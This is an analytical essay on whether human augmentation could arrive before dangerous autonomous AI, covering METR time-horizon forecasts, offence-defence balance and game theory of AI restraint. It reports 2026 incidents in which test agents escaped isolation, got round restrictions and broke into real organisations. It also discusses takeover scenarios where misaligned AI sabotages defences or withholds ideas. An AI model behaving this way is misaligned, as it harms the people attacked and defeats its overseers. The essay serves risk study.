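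## Which would come first, augmentation or autonomous AI?

Augmented people could help with the risk from other people's AI only if they existed before that AI became too powerful to control. *We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 forum post that Shulman answered, estimates both dates. Its author guessed that people would need about 15 years, until 2038, to make their minds far more capable. The author also expected AGI within three or four years, and thought humans would lose control two or three years after that, around 2029. On these estimates, the upgrade would come about nine years too late.

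These are one person's guesses, made without calculation, and the author attached "very big error bars" to the 15 years. Two readers replied with longer estimates. One gave the 15-year figure a probability of "essentially zero", because nobody knows how to raise average human intelligence significantly. This reader thought that even a method that already worked on chimpanzees might need 15 years of adaptation, ethical review and human studies, and that raising human intelligence might take as little as 30 years with radical breakthroughs in science and medicine. The other reader, the former neuroscience student who left to work on AI safety, had once hoped for 15 to 30 years but came to expect 50 to 75, partly because academic institutions obstruct research meant to raise people above normal instead of curing them.

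### What brain interfaces could do by late 2026

Neuralink had put its implant in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French summary of the company's own announcements. By late November the company counted more than 30. It has run trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates in which paralysed people control a computer, a phone or a robotic arm. Another trial aims to restore people's speech.

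Neuralink reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second on average. Several participants reached that range with its implant, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. He is the closest example of an implant making someone better than normal, but he outperformed only the average mouse user, and only at pointing at things on a screen. Others imagined finger movements that stood for letters and typed up to 40 words a minute, slower than the 56 words a minute of the man with ALS who speaks through an implant. Neuralink has tested its device on people with serious neurological conditions, so its results cannot show whether it would improve a healthy person at anything.

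Neuralink's implant also only reads from the brain, and the participant learns what the computer did by looking at the screen. Writing to the brain has advanced little since the touch experiments, where results were at best slightly better than chance.

In late November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that produces the evidence a company needs to apply for approval. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, which is still experimental. The trial will recruit people with ALS, and AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that researchers plan to follow them for 24 months after surgery. If recruitment and surgery took a year, the last follow-up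 would fall in late 2029. By then, according to the guesses in *We have to Upgrade*, people would be losing control of AI. Musk forecast in 2017 that people without disabilities could use such a device by 2025 to 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

### Why medical implants may not lead to enhancement

Medical implants could improve a great deal without bringing enhancement much closer. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes, Paradromics' has about 1,600, and Precision Neuroscience's has about 4,000, which lie on the surface of the brain. Synchron's, which reaches the brain through a blood vessel, has 16. These small numbers are enough because the companies have chosen brain regions whose function is well understood. With a few hundred electrodes in the right place, software can work out which way someone wants to move a cursor or which sound they are trying to make. Adding more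 electrodes makes a device costlier, harder for the body to tolerate and harder to get approved, so a company selling to paralysed patients has little reason to add many.

Some advocates think enhancement would take a few hundred million connections. To get from 4,000 to 200 million, engineers would have to double the number almost 16 times. At one doubling a year they would finish in about 2042, and at one every two years in about 2057. Neuralink's implant transmits by low-power Bluetooth, but to handle the heat and data from hundreds of millions of connections, a device might need optical cables through the skull, an outside power supply and a cooling pump. A regulator might accept that for a dying patient, but seems very unlikely to accept it for a healthy person who wants to think faster.

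Still, medical work solves some problems that an enhancing implant would share. The threads in Neuralink's first patient pulled back from his brain, and after the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients. One reader of *We have to Upgrade* argued that devices with obvious medical uses can attract commercial funding that an alignment project with no product cannot.

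Nick Bostrom had deeper doubts about implants. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that healthy people could get most of an implant's benefits from devices outside the body, without surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Another channel would not help much if interpretation is the slow step. He also noted that brains have no standard format for storing ideas. Each brain develops its own, so nobody could copy a concept like a file from one brain to another, or from a computer to a brain.

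Speech implants have slightly weakened the point about formats, because software can now learn how one man's brain represents the sounds of English. But English has only a few dozen sounds, and the man can signal when the software's output is wrong. An interface for ideas would have to learn far more representations, and to write them as well as read them.

Other routes to augmentation have their own delays. A child born in 2028 from an embryo selected for intelligence would be 25 in 2053. Because of this kind of delay, Shulman thought genetic engineering mattered only if AI took decades. Editing an adult's genes would be quicker, but Shulman's point that adult brains are hard to improve would still apply. Someone in the same discussion suggested copying the gene variants that let a few people sleep very little. Two more waking hours a day would give a researcher about an eighth more time,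 which would help but is far too little to counter superintelligence. Shulman thought an advanced AGI could develop uploading quickly, in which case uploading would probably arrive after the AI it was meant to protect people from.

### How METR measures AI progress

The most widely cited evidence about when autonomous AI might arrive comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. The AI itself might finish in minutes a task that takes a person all day.

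In its simplest form, the method fits a curve *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon (the task length at which the chance is one half) and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 3-hour task 80 percent of the time.

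Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results for several well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR once estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. Others put the doubling time at four months.

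The latest estimates are very uncertain because the best systems can now do most of METR's hardest tasks. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, a level at which METR warned that its measurements were noisy.

The uncertainty about today's horizon affects the race against augmentation less than the doubling time does. If horizons keep doubling every four months, and a year of human work is 2,000 hours, AI starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would reach a one-year horizon in the middle of 2028. Starting from 5 hours, it would get there around the end of 2028, and from 66 hours, in late 2027. A thirteenfold disagreement about today's horizon therefore moves the date by only 15 months. Doubling every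 seven months instead of four would move the middle estimate from 2028 to 2030.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including cases where people failed at a task. Systematic errors could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

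Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for an AI, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 less impressive than it looked, but it does not explain away the growth since then, which was on tasks longer than 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily.

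### Whether the trend applies to real work

METR's tasks have mostly had clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In November 2026 it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In its report on the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that model capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Progress on checkable tasks has continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

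In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because people build them from tasks that are easy to grade. He prefers records of actual work inside AI companies, and finds that the tasks AI can do reliably there are much shorter. He calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

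OpenAI's own figures support part of this. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working alone succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Their 50 percent horizon on real research was therefore probably less than four hours. By then, METR's tests had already measured a horizon of ten hours or more for a model released in February. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

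But in March the agents had managed only 23 percent of the shorter tasks, and in October they did better than that on tasks of four to eight hours, which were twice as long. At that low success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with either of METR's doubling times. Naam's figures suggest that reliability is improving more slowly. A developer who needs dependable work would have to wait longer than one who can run many attempts and keep the best.

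### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects the shortest wait. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

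Their main new evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for the 80 percent from the published version. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on this number, which matters most to the forecast.

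Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of projecting the trend forward, and most gave dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The projections are not independent, since several start from the same estimate of how fast Anthropic is going. The group's earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November, and they could not firmly explain why it was wrong. Their forecasts have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published the previous December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Zvi, a blogger who is also very worried about AI, reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half.

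At the other end, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050, and a group of people with excellent forecasting records said 2047. These dates differ from the AI Futures Project's partly because the definitions differ. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than replacing AI researchers. The experts also answered before METR studied Anthropic. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

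The date that matters here is probably earlier than the institute's date for AGI, because a system that was very good at hacking, persuasion and improving AI could be dangerous without being an excellent tax lawyer. This is a reason to give the earlier forecasts more weight, although the 2027 date relies heavily on one redacted study. A three-year wait seems entirely possible, and a few months ago many informed people expected a 25-year wait.

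### Whether AI could bring augmentation forward

*We have to Upgrade* expresses the hope that AI would help scientists shorten the 15 years. One advocate of denser implants guesses that the kind of connection Merge Labs wants is 30 years away without AI, and at least a decade away with a great deal of it. Even cutting the wait by two-thirds would give a date of 2036 or later.

AI can speed up work done on computers much more than work done on bodies. Suppose 15 years of development consists of nine years of design and analysis and six years of animal studies, surgery and follow-up. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, development would still take 6.9 years, and if it made them a hundred times faster, development would take about 6.1 years. Better simulations might make some of the trials unnecessary, and a frightened government might waive others, but testing whether an electrode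 still works after two years in a living brain takes two years.

AI research doesn't have this wait, since developers can train a small model and test it the same day. Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is also harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Confirming that an implant makes people wiser would be very slow. So AI will probably speed up AI research well before it speeds up neurotechnology as much. The reader who thought 30 years was optimistic expected that nearly any world with such rapid medical progress would already have built a superintelligence and survived it. Augmentation might still be wonderful in that world, but it would have come too late to protect anyone.

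A specialised AI that understood brain signals and little else could avoid this difficulty, because it might help neuroscientists without being dangerous. However, it would not stop other developers from building general systems, so those developers would still have to halt or slow down while the neuroscientists worked.

### A wait of 3 years or 25

The table compares several guesses about when augmentation will arrive with two possible arrival dates for dangerous AI, 2029 and 2051. The genetic row assumes that an embryo is selected soon and that the resulting person starts a career at 25.

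| Route and guess | Arrives | If dangerous AI comes in 2029 | If it comes in 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense implant, with massive AI help | 2036 or later | at least 7 years late | up to 15 years to spare |
| Upgrade, by the forum author's guess | 2038 | 9 years late | 13 years to spare |
| Upgrade, by the sceptical reader's best case | 2053 | 24 years late | 2 years late |
| Genetic selection | 2053 | 24 years late | 2 years late |
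| Dense implant, without AI help | 2056 | 27 years late | 5 years late |

If autonomous AI is three years away, human augmentation would come far too late. Neuralink might still be collecting follow-up data from patients with ALS. There would be no merged people to keep pace with AI, and no augmented researchers to solve alignment or negotiate a pause. Ordinary people would have to do that work, with help from whatever AI they trusted. The only use of brain interfaces likely to be ready is aiding alignment, which only requires reading brain signals.

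A 25-year wait gives the replies a real chance, though some have a better chance than others. Yudkowsky and Soares think even people beyond Einstein's level would need years or decades to make superintelligence safe, and an upgrade in 2038 would give those people 13 years. A few dozen of them might be enough. Musk's plan to keep pace with AI by merging with it depends on billions of people having the device, and 13 years is a short time to persuade most of humanity to have brain surgery.

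The two dates are also linked. If AI takes 25 years because progress slows everywhere, neuroscientists will get much less help from it, and the 30-year guess for a dense implant becomes more relevant than the ten-year one. Augmentation would have the best chance of coming first if AI became very good at biology and then stopped improving for a decade or two, which is more likely to happen through a deliberate halt than by luck.

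A long wait would also give ordinary researchers 25 more years to work on alignment. If the problem would take them 15 years, as in the earlier invented example, they would solve it in 2041 with or without augmented colleagues. Augmentation would then matter only if AI arrived after augmented researchers had solved alignment but before ordinary researchers would have. That period would be much longer if, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, ordinary people are likely to fool themselves about alignment however long they have.

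## Could many defenders contain a few autonomous systems?

If augmentation arrived in time, merged people might vastly outnumber the dangerous AI systems they had to deal with. The objection to merging assumes that one capable misaligned system could still harm everyone. Some threats can spread that widely from a single source, as when one infected traveller starts an epidemic in a city, but others can't, since one burglar cannot rob a whole city. Whether an autonomous AI would be more like the traveller or the burglar depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning how hard it is to do serious harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or repair it.

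### Attempts, costs and delays

Defenders may have to stop every attack, because a single success could be enough for an attacker. Suppose attackers make 100 independent attempts and defenders stop each one with probability 0.99. The chance that the defenders stop all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, they would need to stop each attempt with probability of about 0.999.

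The cost of an attack determines how many attempts people can afford. A group with $1 million can make 100 attempts at $10,000 each. If AI cut the price to $100, the same group could make 10,000, and defenders would have to become 100 times less likely to miss each one to keep the same odds. Defenders can also raise the price, so a defense that attackers can eventually break still helps if breaking it is slow, as with a lock that takes an hour to pick.

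Noticing an attack early matters most when the harm grows by itself, and it then helps defenders much more than having a large majority. If a hostile program starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every day, defenders who can clean up at most 1,000 computers have about ten days to find it. If it doubles every hour, they have about ten hours. Twice as many defenders could clean up 2,000 computers, but that would give them only one more day in the first case and one more hour in the second.

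Real attempts, like the failures of the 20 developers, are seldom independent. If 100 copies of one AI try the same trick, the chance of stopping them all may stay near 99 percent. But an attacker that learns from its failures would be more likely to succeed than calculated.

### When people can recover from a failure

Most successful attacks are not disasters, so defenders with only a 37 percent chance of stopping every attack could still prevent a disaster. Banks, for example, lose money to fraud every day and stay open. If people can recover from 95 percent of the attacks that get through, each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster.

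| Attempts | Chance of stopping them all | Chance of avoiding disaster if people can recover from 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

Recovery helps a lot over 100 attempts but hardly at all over 10,000. However, it also gives defenders a chance to fix whatever went wrong. If they learned enough to halve the risk per attempt after every 100 attempts, the total chance of a disaster would stay below about 10 percent however long the attacks went on.

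Nielsen says humanity has usually dealt with new technology this way, by allowing it and then responding to problems as they appear. He thinks this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will work well for AI in the short term. He expects it to fail if AI's abilities improve too suddenly for institutions to adapt, or if the first serious mistake leaves nobody able to learn from it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

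In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers whether some technology might make disaster almost certain. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black one so far through luck.

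Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He imagines that anybody could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated every piece of glass. Very few people want to destroy a city, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one in a million would do so even if they were certain to be caught. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000.

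Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution reliably solves global coordination problems. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

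A more damaging attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If those five people could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years. Merged defenders who stopped 99 percent of such teams would do an excellent job against the nuclear devices, but the same success rate would be useless against the disease because a single remaining team could kill billions.

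Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that good intentions would help only a little. Merged people mean well, by assumption, so widespread merging would leave fewer people who wanted a catastrophe. But he estimates that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands to devastate civilisation. On a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten, a halving is less than a third of a step. If the critical number is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of three to six steps, halving the number of people who want a catastrophe would leave too few to cause one in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

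Whether defenders could intercept an attack would depend on how long it took to prepare, how visible the preparations were and whether they looked different from legitimate activity. A company training a leading model needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but somebody running a downloaded model on rented computers looks like any other customer. Bostrom doubts that protective technology alone would be enough if attackers still had the advantage after both sides had developed all they could, so he turns to surveillance and global governance.

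### Buterin's defensive technology

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) hopes to shift the balance towards defence without a global authority. Under his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", people would speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and avoid those that concentrate power. He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Filters already remove much of the virus from indoor air, and a software update lets pocket testers detect it in a single breath. Only about 60 percent of people follow the advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected, but that is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

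In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the same thinking to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a misaligned superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

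Buterin's estimate for disease shows how several imperfect defences could together stop an outbreak. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing threefold and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. A disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one on average, and die out. If poor adoption reduced the combined effect to fourfold, each patient would still infect nearly four people. The outcome therefore depends on how widely people install the defences, and Buterin admits that many of them look unrealistic on a short timetable.

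He is also more optimistic about computer security than most experts are. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder could do great damage, but once everyone has one, developers could find the bugs in their own programs before releasing them. He would guard against manipulation by giving each person an AI loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader would face the person "plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer".

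These defences would not have to work perfectly. Buterin thinks that a high chance of its attack even partly failing would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. Bostrom draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, where striking first became much less attractive once both superpowers had missile submarines that an enemy could not expect to destroy all at once. However, an AI that expected its owner to replace it next month would have less reason to be patient, and deterrence does little against people who want the world to end.

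### When the strongest AI is on the other side

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted much of this. He agreed that a rival AI could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack, and suspected that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario. But he doubted that the defenders would have a suitable AI. If the leading systems were all misaligned, they could sabotage the defensive work or leave out the parts that would stop them. If an aligned AI existed but was six months behind, he feared it would lose. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra alignment work to set a careful company back by more than that.

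Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thought a six-month lag would be fine because even a superintelligence would need years to build large physical infrastructure. His argument seems right for attacks that depend on factories and robots, but it is much less reassuring for attacks carried out through software. If AI began to improve itself much faster, even the four-month lag of open-weight models could mean a large gap in ability.

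Other participants doubted that having many AI systems would mean having many independent defenders, because systems trained alike may share the same flaws. Several misaligned superintelligences might also gain more by cooperating against humanity than by protecting it from one another. Yudkowsky doubted that people would build the defences in time even where they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before these became a problem.

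Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about what to defend against. Buterin would mostly "armor the sheep" and do less to hunt wolves. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because dressing everyone in body armour is impractical. He would make sure that the most powerful AI at any time was aligned. But Buterin concedes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Having many defenders then doesn't help much, unless some of them are nearly as capable as the attacker.

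### What augmented defenders would add

People who had not merged with AI could do most of the defending by using aligned AI. They could run thousands of copies at once to search for software flaws, watch for new diseases and look for dangerous systems. Merging would strengthen this defense only if augmented people added something these defenders lacked.

Merged people would be most valuable as defenders if nobody had an unmerged AI they could trust. By assumption, merged people keep control of their AI part, so their loyalty would not be in doubt. But if the AI part were just as safe without a brain, people could run it alone and have as many trustworthy defenders as their computers allowed. The best argument for including merged people in the defence is therefore that an AI might be safe only under the constant correction by a brain that McConaghy proposes. The number of defenders would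 then grow slowly, because each one would require a person willing to merge.

Augmented people might also be better at catching a treacherous AI. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had missed, the AI might be deliberately withholding ideas. More intelligent experts could run this check on a more capable AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the result meant. An AI could fund many impressive projects and omit only those that threatened it, and some of its owners would not find that suspicious.

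Buterin values brain interfaces partly because they could let people share their thoughts and intentions in much more detail. That might make it easier to organise a defence or notice when someone is being manipulated. He also wants local authorities to run their own defences so that no single AI can disable them all. Merged people living under many governments might help with that, but they would be much less independent if the same company made the AI part of each person.

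### Defending at human speed

A merged defender who has to think before acting may respond too late. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that even simple automated systems sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can react. Their examples include the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which rapid automated trading contributed to. Nielsen puts the loss at more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. American regulators found that prices stabilised after an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. People had designed the safeguard beforehand, so it worked without anyone having to make a decision during the crash.

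Merging could shorten the delay without removing it. If an intrusion doubles every minute and a defender takes five minutes to approve a response, the intrusion grows 32-fold in that time. A merged defender who took half as long would face an intrusion just under six times its original size, which could be a great improvement. An automatic system that responded in one second would face almost no growth.

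Automatic defences also make mistakes. Suppose defenders monitor a million AI tasks a day, of which ten are dangerous, and their software judges 99 percent of tasks correctly. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Checking each for five minutes would take more than 100 people a full working day. Defenders could let the software pause anything it flags, since they can restart a paused task, and have people make only the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as disconnecting a hospital or attacking another country's data centre.

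Under that arrangement, merged people would design the defences, decide when to use the drastic ones and investigate afterwards, but autonomous AI would do the defending during a fast attack. Merged people would therefore need autonomous systems of their own, and would have to align them.

### What happened in the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

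The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. That was four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began. A program that doubled its reach every day would have grown about 500-fold in those nine days.

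Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three of the company's models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems.

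Both companies could shut down their own agents. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after the agent being trained got round its internet restrictions. Defenders could not do this if the owner were hostile, or if a copy of an open-weight model were running on computers they could not find. Hundreds of agents also shared information and worked together in the July attack, which makes it harder to treat attempts as independent.

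Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give some idea of how often a model might attempt such things. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that an early version of OpenAI's Astra completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs would be 97 percent for Astra and 48 percent for the older model. The attacks were simulated and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so these figures do not estimate how the public version would behave. But if behaviour this common in tests appeared outside them, it could not be dismissed as a fluke.

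None of these incidents became a catastrophe, which is some evidence that people can recover from the failures of present systems, but weak evidence about rare disasters. If each incident had a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, ten in a row would still avoid it about 6 percent of the time. The known incidents also exclude any break-ins that nobody noticed.

A superintelligence could behave differently from agents trying to raise a test score. It might wait until its owner could no longer switch it off, and avoid small failures from which people could learn how to stop it. Nielsen expects those who worry about AI to keep seeming wrong for some time, because people will solve many of the early problems. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy did have experience with explosives, but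 of a different kind. A more informative test for AI would give the attackers a newer model than the defenders, and measure how large a gap the defenders could survive.

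## Could augmented humans agree on limits and enforce them?

Defenders would have fewer systems to contain if developers agreed not to build the most dangerous ones. Augmented people might be better than today's negotiators at reaching such an agreement, and better at catching anyone who broke it. How much augmentation would help depends on what prevents an agreement now.

### A game with two builders

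Suppose two governments each decide whether to build a powerful autonomous AI or hold back. The table shows what one of them gets depending on what the other does.

| This government's choice | Other government holds back | Other government builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 4 | 1 |
| Build, with a penalty of 2 at probability *q* | 4 − 2*q* | 1 − 2*q* |

Without a penalty, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 more by building than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both held back.

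Suppose inspectors catch a builder with probability *q* and impose a penalty of 2. The expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds the gain of 1 when *q* is above one half. Holding back is then better whatever the other side does, and neither government has to trust the other. A penalty of 4 would lower the threshold to one quarter.

Augmentation could help most directly by improving detection. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would turn building from slightly profitable to slightly unprofitable. But augmented builders might also be better at hiding their work, so *q* would rise only if augmentation helped inspectors more than builders.

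Augmented people might also understand the payoffs better. Suppose there is an even chance of losing control of the AI, whether one side builds it or both do, and that losing control would leave both sides with 0. Building alone is then worth 2 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A government that recognised this would hold back as long as its rival did. If the rival built, the government would build too, because an even chance of getting 1 is better than a certain 0.

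Trust matters in this version of the game. If *t* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*t* and building is worth 2*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*), so holding back is better once *t* exceeds one third. In the original game, trust would not change the decision, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by building.

Augmentation does not by itself reduce what a builder stands to gain. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI could give the groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power. If a builder always gained 3 units more by building than by holding back, a penalty of 2 units would not deter anybody, even with perfect detection. Merging could mean that governments with merged workers give up less by holding back, but it would not change what a builder without such workers gives up.

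### Whether more able people cooperate better

Experiments offer some evidence that more intelligent people cooperate better under certain conditions. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test, then invited high and low scorers to separate sessions without telling them how the groups were chosen. The whole study had 792 participants and used several games.

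In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round, the players had a 75 percent chance of playing another round together. Otherwise, they moved on to new partners.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable partnership for 2 extra points. The high scorers were better at sticking to a plan, but they do not seem to have been nicer people, since the two groups gave similar answers about whether cooperating felt right or made them feel good.

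The more intelligent players largely lost their advantage when the chance of another round fell to 50 percent. Both groups then cooperated little, except in one unusual session, though cooperation could still have earned them more points. A defector whose partner never cooperated again would gain 2 points at once and lose 23 in every later round. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, there is one later round on average, so the expected loss was 23 points, compared with 69 when the chance was 75 percent. Higher intelligence was not enough to get people to cooperate profitably when they expected the relationship to be short. It also made no lasting difference in games where nobody could gain by breaking a cooperative arrangement.

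If the two governments played their game repeatedly, the threat of ending cooperation for good could sustain restraint only if the chance of another round were at least one third. This is a serious problem for AI, because a government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent lead would expect no next round. Limits on smaller steps, such as the size of each new training run, might hold for longer, since rivals could respond to a violation before it became decisive.

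Merged people would also have to deal with people who had not merged. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) studied 214 people in Heidelberg, comparing groups that mixed high and low scorers on an intelligence test with groups that separated them. Overall, the mixed groups cooperated and earned more. Low scorers did better than they did among themselves, apparently because they learned from the others. High scorers did worse than among themselves, at least in the first half, and became less willing to forgive a partner who had defected. Proto and colleagues attribute this to the low scorers' mistakes, because harsher strategies tend to do better when more of the other players make errors.

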